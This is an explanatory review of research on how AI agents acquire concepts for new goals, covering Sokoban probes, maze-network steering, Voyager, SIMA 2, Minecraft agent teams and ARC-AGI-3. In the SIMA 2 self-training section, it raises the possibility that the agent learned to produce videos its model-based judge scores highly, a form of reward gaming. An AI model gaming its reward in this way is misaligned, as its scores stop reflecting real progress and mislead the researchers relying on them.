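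Bush and colleagues then changed the activity. They built puzzles in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally took the short one. For each square on the short path, they added the pattern that a probe associated with "the agent will never step here". On the first square of the long path, they added the pattern for stepping onto it. In other puzzles, they did the same with the route of a box. They counted a change as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route. For comparison, they also added random patterns of similar strength:

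| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe pattern | Agent's path: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the random patterns, but the probe patterns did much better on average in every layer. The researchers marked only the first square of the long path, so the network had to fill in the rest of the new plan itself. This is stronger evidence than the analysis of the XLand agents, because DeepMind read those agents' activity but did not change it. The Sokoban agent also had no labelled answers for these concepts during training, so it must have acquired them because they helped it solve puzzles.

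The timing of these concepts' development supports the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. Extra time to think reliably helped the copies solve more puzzles only after the probes could read these concepts well.

The two concepts describe what this agent is going to do, but a full world model would also predict the results of moves it would never make. The agent seemed to plan sensibly on unusual boards, such as ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared during play, but its only goal was always to push boxes onto targets. The concepts therefore pass the first two tests for a concept, but the third, reuse for a new goal, remains open. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown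 whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Redirecting a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that gave an agent a different destination by changing its network's activity. The network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

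The network has 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers about halfway through. Mini and colleagues found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. To check what these 11 grids did, they replaced the grids' values with those from another maze and looked at which move the agent preferred at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The grids therefore affected behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carried some other information.

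The researchers then set one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value. The agent often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To score this effect, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the path to that place. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 after changing one number and 0.695 after changing one in each of the 11 grids. At a constant probability of 0.647 per move, the agent would have a 1.3% chance of completing a ten-move path without a mistake, although it could still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than either change, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Places far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach.

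This network has no goal input, and its training never rewarded it for going to an empty square. The researchers still gave it that goal by using a concept it already had, the position of the cheese. So an agent's concepts can be used to give it goals even when its designers built no way for it to receive them. But changing these grids can only specify a location. To send the agent to the nearest dead end, someone would first have to find it and mark its position.

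## Where do agents built on language models get the concepts for a new goal?

The networks that played Sokoban and looked for cheese had no concepts before training, so every distinction they made came from their environments. A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text. It has met words such as "purple", "heavier" and "odd number" many times before anyone connects it to an environment. An agent built on a language model can therefore get the concepts for a new goal from three places:

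- the text that the model learned from before it ever acted
- further training in an environment, which changes the model's weights
- notes and programs that the agent writes during use, while the weights stay the same

Success on a new goal often doesn't show which of these sources mattered. If an agent makes a compass in Minecraft, it may have found the recipe by experiment, or the language model may have learned it from one of the many guides to the game. The most informative experiments remove one source and measure what the agent can still do.

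### Writing programs and keeping them

*Voyager* (2023) describes an early agent that relied on text and on its own programs. It played Minecraft using GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. *Voyager* only sent queries to GPT-4, so the model's weights never changed. The agent worked in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task, based on the agent's surroundings, its inventory, and the tasks it has already completed or failed.
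2. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task. The program controls the player through Mineflayer, a software library for Minecraft bots.
3. The program runs, and a critic, also a language model, checks whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the critic's feedback goes into the next attempt.
4. If the task is complete, the program goes into a *skill library*, a store of programs that the agent can call again for later goals.

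For each new task, a smaller model, GPT-3.5, writes a general suggestion for solving it. The agent uses this suggestion and feedback from the game to search the library for relevant programs. A new program for making a bucket could then call an older one for smelting iron.

According to the project's page on MineDojo, Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents and reached key milestones up to 15.3 times faster. It could also use its library of stored programs for unfamiliar tasks in a new Minecraft world, where other methods struggled. Such programs can therefore help an agent with tasks that combine familiar steps in new ways.

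But the new world had the same items and recipes as the old one, and GPT-4 had learned about both from text. GPT-4's knowledge also shaped what the agent practised. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later study that gave Voyager images, the prompt for proposing tasks steers the agent towards collecting the game's resources, from wood to diamond. Voyager itself didn't use images. Mineflayer gives programs the names of nearby blocks, so the agent never had to learn what iron ore looks like.

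### What training in games adds

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) measured how much an agent can do with knowledge from text, without training in an environment. The agent, also called SIMA 2, sees only the images on the screen and acts with a virtual keyboard and mouse. It starts from Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini model. The team first trained it to imitate people playing games while following instructions such as "craft a stone axe". A larger Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue to some of the training examples. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. Altogether, the agent trained in seven commercial games and three research environments.

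Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in these environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 2 came close to human players and succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1.

Gemini could have had the concepts and still scored low. To reach a campfire, a model must turn what it sees into exact key presses and mouse movements, and some tasks had a time limit of only three seconds. Gameplay training may mostly have taught Gemini to act on distinctions it could already make.

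SIMA 1 learned language only from the descriptions that came with its gameplay recordings, so it understood only their vocabulary. SIMA 2 can go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato" and follow instructions in French, German, Mandarin and emojis, although all its gameplay data were in English. These are new names for things it can already distinguish, and Gemini had learned from text what the names refer to. SIMA 2 also accepts sketches, so a user can mark a place or path that would be hard to describe in words.

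However, training in games made SIMA 2 score about 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 out of 50 types, while SIMA 1 did so for two. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 1 struggled to find a campfire, although campfires had appeared in its training games. SIMA 2 saw one in the distance, walked over and reported finding it. People who had never played these games succeeded at their first attempts on about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks.

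ASKA is a better test of generalisation than Minecraft because it came out only in 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained far less about it. But many of its objects, such as campfires, berries and tools, are common in other games. SIMA 2's success in ASKA is therefore good evidence that it can recognise familiar things in an unfamiliar style, but weaker evidence that it can learn a new concept.

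### Learning from tasks and rewards that a model provides

The SIMA Team then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts.

The team first had SIMA 2 practice a fixed set of tasks, such as putting out a campfire and finding a rain collector. It initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them, but after several rounds of practice it succeeded on all of them. Its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in ASKA. When Gemini also proposed the tasks, SIMA 2 learned to use ASKA's unusual crafting menu. With a person giving it instructions, this version built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

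The scores on the fixed tasks may exaggerate the improvement, because the same model provided both the training rewards and the final scores. SIMA 2 could have learned partly to produce videos that this model rates highly. The shelter is better evidence because building it requires real progress in the game.

The method also depends on what Gemini can recognise in a video. If two objects differ in a way Gemini can't detect, it can't reward the agent for choosing the right one. Practice can teach the agent how to act on the distinctions Gemini makes, but these rewards do little to teach it others.

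Some of what SIMA 2 learned carried over to new environments. After practising in city scenes produced by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds, it improved on most of the new tasks it was tested on in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom.

### Four agents finish Minecraft

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes four agents whose only goal was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. DreamerV3 had learned to find diamonds from rewards alone, but these agents used Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model with extensive prior knowledge of Minecraft. They acted by writing programs for Mineflayer, as Voyager did, but unlike Voyager they had no separate module to propose tasks and no ready-made system for storing skills.

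The agents won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and died 605 times. They played on the Easy setting. This was a single run, so it gives no success rate.

By contrast, Gemini Pro scored only 7.0% with a keyboard and mouse. Gemini 4 Argon is a newer model, but it also had a much easier interface. Mineflayer reports exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, including blocks hidden behind rock, and an add-on plans walking routes. The agents could therefore use what the model had learned from text without first learning to see or move.

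Faldor and colleagues also counted how often the agents reused their own code. The agents kept 42 helper functions available between programs. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. All four agents used a helper function with this fix, which appears in 655 programs (24% of the total). Another helper, which stops leftover code from earlier programs, appears in 1,519 (55%).

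The agents used what they stored. Their instructions were to build reusable tools and record lessons, but didn't specify which ones. However, both of these helpers deal with software problems and are not concepts about the Minecraft world. All the programs also served the same final goal, so the counts don't show how useful the helpers would be for a different one.

### What did the agents recall, and what did they discover?

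Faldor and colleagues say that the run does not test whether agents can play a game they have never seen. The overall plan probably came from text. For example, the agents hid in shelters two blocks high to escape Endermen, which are nearly three blocks tall. The agents had a web search tool, but their programs made no network requests and their messages mentioned no web sources.

They still had to discover facts about their particular world, which the game had generated at random. To find the underground stronghold that leads to the dragon, one agent threw two magical eyes from different places. Each eye flies towards the stronghold, so the agent recorded the two directions and calculated where the lines cross. It could have recalled this method, but it had to work out the location in this world. Its estimate was 43 metres from the right room, which was more than a kilometre from the agents'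 village.

The fight with the dragon is harder to classify. Ten crystals on tall pillars restore the dragon's health, a well-known fact about the game. The agents opened the portal to the dragon after 13 hours and 17 minutes, but none of them pointed out that the crystals kept healing the dragon until about 21 hours into the run. The agent that did also worked out how to reach the crystals without a pickaxe, by stacking dirt beside each pillar, punching the crystal and digging back down. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

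The model may have learned what the crystals do without this fact coming up in the agents' reasoning. The solution involved finding another way up, so the agents may instead have considered the crystals and thought them out of reach. It is less likely that the model had never learned this fact. One could check by asking the same model in a fresh session what heals the dragon, and by searching the agents' earlier notes and reasoning for the crystals.

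A correct answer in a fresh session, like a successful probe, would show only that the model contains the information. The agents did not act effectively on the crystals for almost eight hours after the portal opened, whatever information the model contained about them.

### Do agents reuse the skills they store?

An agent benefits from a library of programs only if it reuses them. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, measured reuse in two systems that solve mathematics problems. LEGO-Prover had collected more than 20,000 lemmas, which are small proven results. Only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts that led to finished proofs, and only one appeared word for word in more than one solution. Across 3,201 questions, TroVE kept 15 Python functions and reused only two of them, in a total of three correct solutions.

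Removing the libraries did little to reduce performance. In a small test with 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer when it could not share anything between problems. TroVE did better without its library on three of four sets of questions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues think the systems succeeded mainly because of repeated attempts and error correction.

In a follow-up, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested LEGO-Prover with newer language models. They compared it with a simpler method that asks the model for a formal proof directly. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation as an attempt with the simpler method, or 14 times as much with the model o3-mini. The table shows the share of problems solved, on test sets of different sizes:

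| Language model | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover seemed to benefit from its library, but the advantage disappeared or reversed once both methods used the same amount of computation. The researchers again found no direct reuse of lemmas and no sign that the system adapted old lemmas to new problems.

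These failures may depend on the kind of problem. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE were too varied, and that standard Python libraries already covered what those questions had in common. Minecraft tasks overlap much more, because nearly all involve finding, carrying and crafting things.

*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found far more reuse in Minecraft. The agents are in groups of three, and each agent plays in its own copy of the same world. Every morning in the game, each agent chooses its own goal, and at the next dawn it writes down what it has learned. It keeps records of places and events to itself and shares general lessons and programs with the group. A language model merges the shared lessons every two days, for example by combining several reports of the same mistake into one rule.

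After 30 game days, each agent could use about 132 programs and had written about 44 of them itself. With each of the four language models Yuan and colleagues tested, 62% to 65% of the agents' calls to stored programs used a program another agent had written.

The researchers compared OpenKAGE with other methods, using ten groups of three agents for each. The hardest milestones were to obtain obsidian and to enter the Nether:

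| Method | Diamond tools | Obsidian | Nether | Deaths per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenKAGE | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 16.2 |
| OpenKAGE without sharing | 21 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 17.4 |
| OpenKAGE with unmerged lessons | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 17.6 |
| No lasting memory or skills | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 27.9 |
| Voyager, rebuilt for this test | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 228.9 |

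The six agents with obsidian came from four of the ten OpenKAGE groups. If memory and skills made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance (210/4,845) that all four successful groups out of 20 were OpenKAGE groups. Some OpenKAGE agents also obtained obsidian with each of the other three language models, but none of the 120 agents without lasting memory did. The evidence for individual parts of the system is weaker, and Yuan and colleagues say that ten runs per version are too few to establish which parts matter.

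Storing and reusing knowledge isn't always enough. Among the agents with unmerged lessons, about 60% of program calls used another agent's work, yet none of these agents obtained obsidian. Two had complete instructions for making it and followed them for days without success.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' objection about computation also applies to OpenKAGE, which processed about 4.2 times as much text as the version without lasting memory. Some of its advantage may therefore come from extra reasoning. Giving agents without a library the same amount of reasoning per game day would be a useful test.

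### Does free exploration help with later goals?

OpenKAGE agents always chose their own goals, so the main experiment doesn't test what happens when someone assigns a new one. To test whether the knowledge was useful to other agents, Yuan and colleagues gave one group's lessons and programs to new groups that used a weaker language model. Seven of nine agents that received them found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started with nothing. The agents that received them also died less often, 19.7 times each on average compared with 25.7. But the new agents played in the same generated world for the same length of time, and they also chose their own goals.

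In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed 13 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of the objects and could walk, jump, carry, place and throw things. No one gave them a task, although a file in their workspace described them as curious and easily bored. The island reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes and programs.

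The agents built towers, laid out patterns, invented sports and carried out experiments. Cloos and colleagues then gave them four goals, with one hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents that had no notes about the island:

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours of notes | Agents with no notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
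| Put objects on the highest peak, the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The first goal depends on a hidden rule. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. One experienced agent built six towers on average, which takes at least 18 extra cubes. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this technique from the agent's notes, its average fell to two towers, and its scores on the other three goals stayed the same.

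Erasing the note shows where the skill came from much more precisely than comparing scores could. All the agents used the same model weights, so text and earlier training can't explain the difference between the two versions. The experiment also combines two of the tests for a concept, since changing the stored information changed the agent's behaviour, and the information helped with a goal the agent didn't have when it wrote the note.

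Another note contained something the island's designers didn't know. Six agents found that a cube flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump, because it keeps the speed of the jump. One agent landed a cube on the Spire in 60 seconds with this note, but needed 19 minutes without it. Erasing the note also led the agent to put more objects on the Spire, probably because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable. A stored skill can therefore hinder an agent when another method is better for its goal.

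Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent had written that placing cubes by hand was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Its towers became significantly taller after the researchers erased this from its notes. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto platforms, and it never stood on one in the 30 hours or the later tests.

The agents that explored for 30 hours had experience that the others lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that free exploration is better than 30 hours of assigned practice. The later goals also resembled things many agents had already done on their own, such as stacking cubes and climbing the Spire. Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026) reports that Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but wanted more evidence about the cognition behind the behaviour.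 Her reservation matters more to whether the agents were really playing than to the results with edited notes.

The agents mostly discovered new facts about things they could already describe. The concepts "rock", "throw" and "cube" came from the interface and from text, and an agent only had to find out how they were connected. The same might be true of the goal "fetch the heavier cube". A language model already has the concept "heavier", but the island's descriptions list only properties such as position, size, shape and colour, so the agent would have to invent a way to measure weight. For example, it could throw each cube at the same object and compare how far the object moves. It could then save the measurement as a program and reuse it for later goals about weight. The experiments with throwing heights suggest that such agents can invent measurements of this kind.

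### Changing a familiar game

A clearer way to separate recall from discovery is to change a game the model knows. Renaming the items keeps the rules the same but makes it harder for the agent to recall what it has read. If Minecraft called its iron "dax", an agent that can identify items by how they behave should soon recognise dax as iron and use what it knows about iron, while an agent that depends on the word would have to learn about dax from scratch.

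Changing a rule is a harder test, because the agent's knowledge is now wrong. Suppose the crystals do nothing and the dragon instead recovers whenever it lands on stone. An agent that relies on recall would keep destroying crystals. The agents in the Minecraft run could read the dragon's health through their programs, so agents with the same access would have the information to notice that destroying crystals made no difference. Researchers could measure how long the agents take to give up the old rule and how long they take to find the new one. A control group in the ordinary game would show how much of any delay comes from the fight itself.

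The island already contains one rule of this kind. Throwing a rock creates cubes, which nothing a model has read about ordinary rocks would suggest. Almost all of the 13 agents discovered this during their 30 hours. However, they had no earlier belief about the island to overcome, and a false belief can last a long time, as it did for the agent that kept throwing cubes instead of placing them. ARC-AGI-3 instead gives agents as little as possible to recall, using unfamiliar games without instructions.

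## Can an agent work out both the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar world?

AdA had to discover hidden rules, but its input included the goal. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, the agent must discover the goal as well. Within six months, the best score rose from below 1% to almost 100%.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes turn-based games. On each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and either presses one of five keys, clicks a cell or uses undo. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The prompt for language models contains an instruction to win the game but no explanation of how to do so.

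The designers used only basic notions that people have without special training: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical, rotated or inside one another, and things can fall, bounce or pursue their own goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and they do not use green to mean "go".

The first level of each game introduces the controls and is so easy that random play sometimes wins it. Later levels add rules that the player must combine with earlier ones. In the game tu93, the player seems to need only a way through a maze at first, then a way to deal with guards, and then a way past moving patrols. This order comes from the programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

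Winning a level is also a clue to the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the agent sees only the grid and the number of its current level. Suppose the number goes up when a block reaches a yellow square in the top row. The goal could be to cover the yellow square or to get the block to the top. If the yellow square is outside the top row on the next level, the agent can find out which.

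### Scoring against people

An agent that tries everything will eventually solve many puzzles, so the score depends on how many actions it takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, it scores (h/a)², with h/a capped at 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Later levels have more weight, so the weights in a five-level game are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼)/15 ≈ 47%.

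The ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that someone has solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. The baseline for a level is the median among only the people who completed it.

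Official scores for commercial models come from 55 other games, which the foundation keeps private. These games are harder than the public ones and share few rules with them.

### From below 1% to almost 100%

The foundation held a preview competition with three hidden games in the summer of 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that used reinforcement learning during play to predict which actions would change the picture. This reduced useless clicks but did not identify which changes were worth making. Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71% by building a map of the positions it had seen and the moves between them. Both relied on exploring widely enough to come across a win.

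At launch, the best language model on the full benchmark was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%. Trouble reading the grid did not explain the low score. Researchers at Duke University built a *harness* (the software that connects a model to a game) that let the model run code to search its own history. With this harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it still scored 0% on another.

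By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2% and finished five public games that no model had finished before, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with scores in the foundation's standard harness, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports for the later models:

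| Model | Standard harness | Best leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Many smaller or cheaper models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. In October 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle comes with worked examples of its rule, but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Such models are apparently much better at inferring a rule from given examples than at producing informative examples through their own actions.

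### How much depends on memory

The gap between the two columns comes from what a model can remember. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it wrote with them, but the oldest were deleted once the record passed 175,000 characters. It therefore had to work out much of the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

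Astra's scores show the same effect at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning state preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra hardly needed the extra effort when its memory was intact. The gain in the bottom row is surprising, because a model that does no private reasoning should have little reasoning to lose. Some of that gain probably comes from summarising the old history instead of cutting it off.

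The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts such settings as fair if they are available to all customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness still compares companies more equally, but the preserved version is more informative about whether an agent can learn a game, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

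With maximum effort and preserved reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even when it succeeded. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without raising its count. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game, while people cost about $13 per game attempted.

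### What Astra wrote while playing

In the standard harness, Astra chose what to carry forward and developed a shorthand for it. In the game s5i5, the player appears to extend, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms by clicking controls. One of Astra's notes reads "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)". It lists three operations and the cells that perform them, so a click at (59,11) apparently lengthens the mechanism with colour number 14. Another note contains the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In the game wa30, Astra recorded the turn, its position, and that it was facing west and carrying nothing.

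Opus 5 did this before Astra. It translated games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For tu93, it first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then one for combat and another for the movements of patrols. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what happened, so that a mismatch would reveal a mistake in its rules. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so these runs measure the model and its software together.

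### Are the notes concepts?

Researchers can read Astra's notes directly, so they do not need a probe to find a distinction in them. But the notes are only part of Astra's memory. In the highest-scoring set-up, it also keeps a private reasoning state that ARC Prize cannot see.

The second test is whether changing the information changes the behaviour. Comparing the two harnesses is a crude version of this test. Astra did much worse at the same effort when it lost part of its memory, but it lost too much at once to show that any particular note guided a move. A researcher could instead swap the coordinates of "rotate" and "14+" in the notes and see whether Astra clicks on the wrong control. It might correct itself after one click, which would show that it also checks its notes against the picture. The programs influence Astra's behaviour more directly whenever it follows a route that one of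 them has calculated.

Reuse for a new goal is harder to judge because the goal may stay much the same throughout a game. Later levels require earlier rules in new arrangements, and Astra's nearly perfect scores show that it can carry those rules over. A stricter test would be to ask Astra, after it finishes tu93, to lure a patrol into a dead end. The game never rewards this, but Astra's program for patrol movements should help. If a copy of Astra without the notes and programs needed many more actions, that would show that the original was reusing what it had learned.

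### Concepts in notes and concepts in weights

An agent can store concepts in files it consults as well as in its network. Astra's weights didn't change while it played, so everything it learned about a game was in its notes, code or working memory. StochasticGoose instead stored what it learned in its weights.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition agent that relies on files in a similar way. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. These files remain available when the model's working memory fills up. No weights are trained on the test games. The agent uses an openly available language model, compressed to fit on one graphics processor, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

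An agent can write a note after a single observation, and a person can check or correct it. Learning through notes also leaves the rest of the model unchanged, whereas training SIMA 2 on games made it worse at mathematics. But a note helps only if the agent keeps it and looks it up.

A note also depends on the model's weights for its meaning. "Facing west" is useful to Astra because the model already knows what directions are. One could argue that notes in words only rearrange distinctions the model already has, but programs can also carry out calculations that the network could not do reliably by itself. A patrol solver might let Astra solve levels it otherwise could not, and it would then count as a new concept by Cao and Yang's standard. Showing this would require comparing Astra with and without the solver on the same levels.

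### New combinations or new distinctions?

The rules of every game can be described using objects, space, simple physics and agents. Language models have been trained on text about all of these, so for Astra most of the games are probably new combinations of familiar concepts. The colours are more like new names. Astra can learn what colour 14 does in s5i5 only from that game, but once it has seen the mechanism grow, it can describe the effect in familiar terms.

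An agent like StochasticGoose, by contrast, has no concept of a patrol or a rotation before it plays, so it has to learn a new distinction to solve a level that depends on patrols.

The ARC Prize Foundation tried to make the games different from one another. It considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This test is lenient. If each game needs a 100-line program and the two programs share 80 lines, a program for both needs 120 lines. That is only 40% shorter than 200, so the pair passes. An agent could therefore bring many reusable parts to a game that counts as new.

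Training may have supplied some of those parts. ARC Prize warns that developers could train models on large numbers of artificial games in the same style, and believes that something similar happened with its earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour numbering for those earlier puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention it. ARC Prize does not report whether Astra trained on such games. If Astra did, its success would be closer to that of AdA, which selects from a family of rules it has practised.

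The foundation's rules require each game to use only basic notions and be solvable by an untrained person in about 20 minutes. This excludes games that depend on a notion people lack, which would better test whether an agent can form new distinctions. ARC-AGI-3 therefore can't show whether an agent could form a concept as foreign to it as number would be to a mind that had never encountered mathematics. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

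ARC Prize itself points out that the games have deterministic rules, closed-ended goals and a narrow format, unlike the real world. Determinism makes learning much easier. If a click lengthens a mechanism once, it will do so again in the same situation, so a single failed prediction proves that the agent's rules are wrong. If a door opened on only 30% of pushes, one failed prediction would be weak evidence of that. Closed-ended goals also let the agent know when it has understood enough, because the level ends.

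### Actions missing from the agent's symbols

*SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on household tasks that require an action missing from their initial list of symbols. Its own agent, also called SCOPE, describes a simulated home as a set of logical facts, such as which objects it can pick up. GPT-4o, a model that handles images and text, uses these facts to write a plan. A conventional program checks the plan for logical errors, such as opening a container that is already open, and the agent then tries the plan in the simulator. If the plan fails at either stage, the agent corrects the plan or the facts. It also keeps counts in memory of which facts tend to be missing when an action fails, and which step usually comes before that action in successful plans.

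The tasks came in three phases, each with a different category, such as housekeeping or food. Each category needed at least one type of action that the agent's initial symbols did not cover. The simulator reset after every task, but the agent kept its memory. Zhan and colleagues compared SCOPE with three other methods that also used GPT-4o. VILA plans without logical symbols, ISR-LLM adds a logic checker, and NESYC uses a conventional planner that searches the symbols for a solution. These are the success rates in VirtualHome, one of two simulators, where complex tasks take the agent through several rooms:

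| Method | Basic, unchanging | Basic, new actions | Complex, unchanging | Complex, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA | 55.4% | 47.8% | 45.2% | 38.1% |
| ISR-LLM | 65.8% | 58.1% | 62.3% | 54.5% |
| NESYC | 90.1% | 56.3% | 84.3% | 50.9% |
| SCOPE | 88.2% | 87.6% | 86.5% | 79.4% |

NESYC was slightly better than SCOPE on basic tasks when its symbols were sufficient, but lost more than 30 percentage points when they were not. A planner can't use an action that its symbols don't represent, however well it searches. The paper's text reports that SCOPE's average advantage over NESYC with new actions was only 11.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the gaps of about 30 points in the paper's results.

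Zhan and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. In complex VirtualHome scenes, the full version produced facts complete enough for a conventional planner to find a plan in 90.8% of tasks. The share fell to 75.6% without the memory, 74.3% without the feedback from checking and trying plans, and 61.6% without either. The full version recovered only 64.1% of the facts that mattered for a task.

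GPT-4o had already learned from text how people wash clothes or cook, so the missing actions were new only to the list of symbols. SCOPE records its corrections in a file of objects and their states, but the researchers wrote the separate file that defines the possible properties and actions. It therefore seems to learn which of these predefined properties matter in a home rather than invent new ones. The simulator also helps by reporting why an action failed, for example because the agent could not find or reach an object. Zhan and colleagues note that a robot in a real home would have to work out such reasons from its sensors.

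## Does a new goal attach to the concept that was meant?

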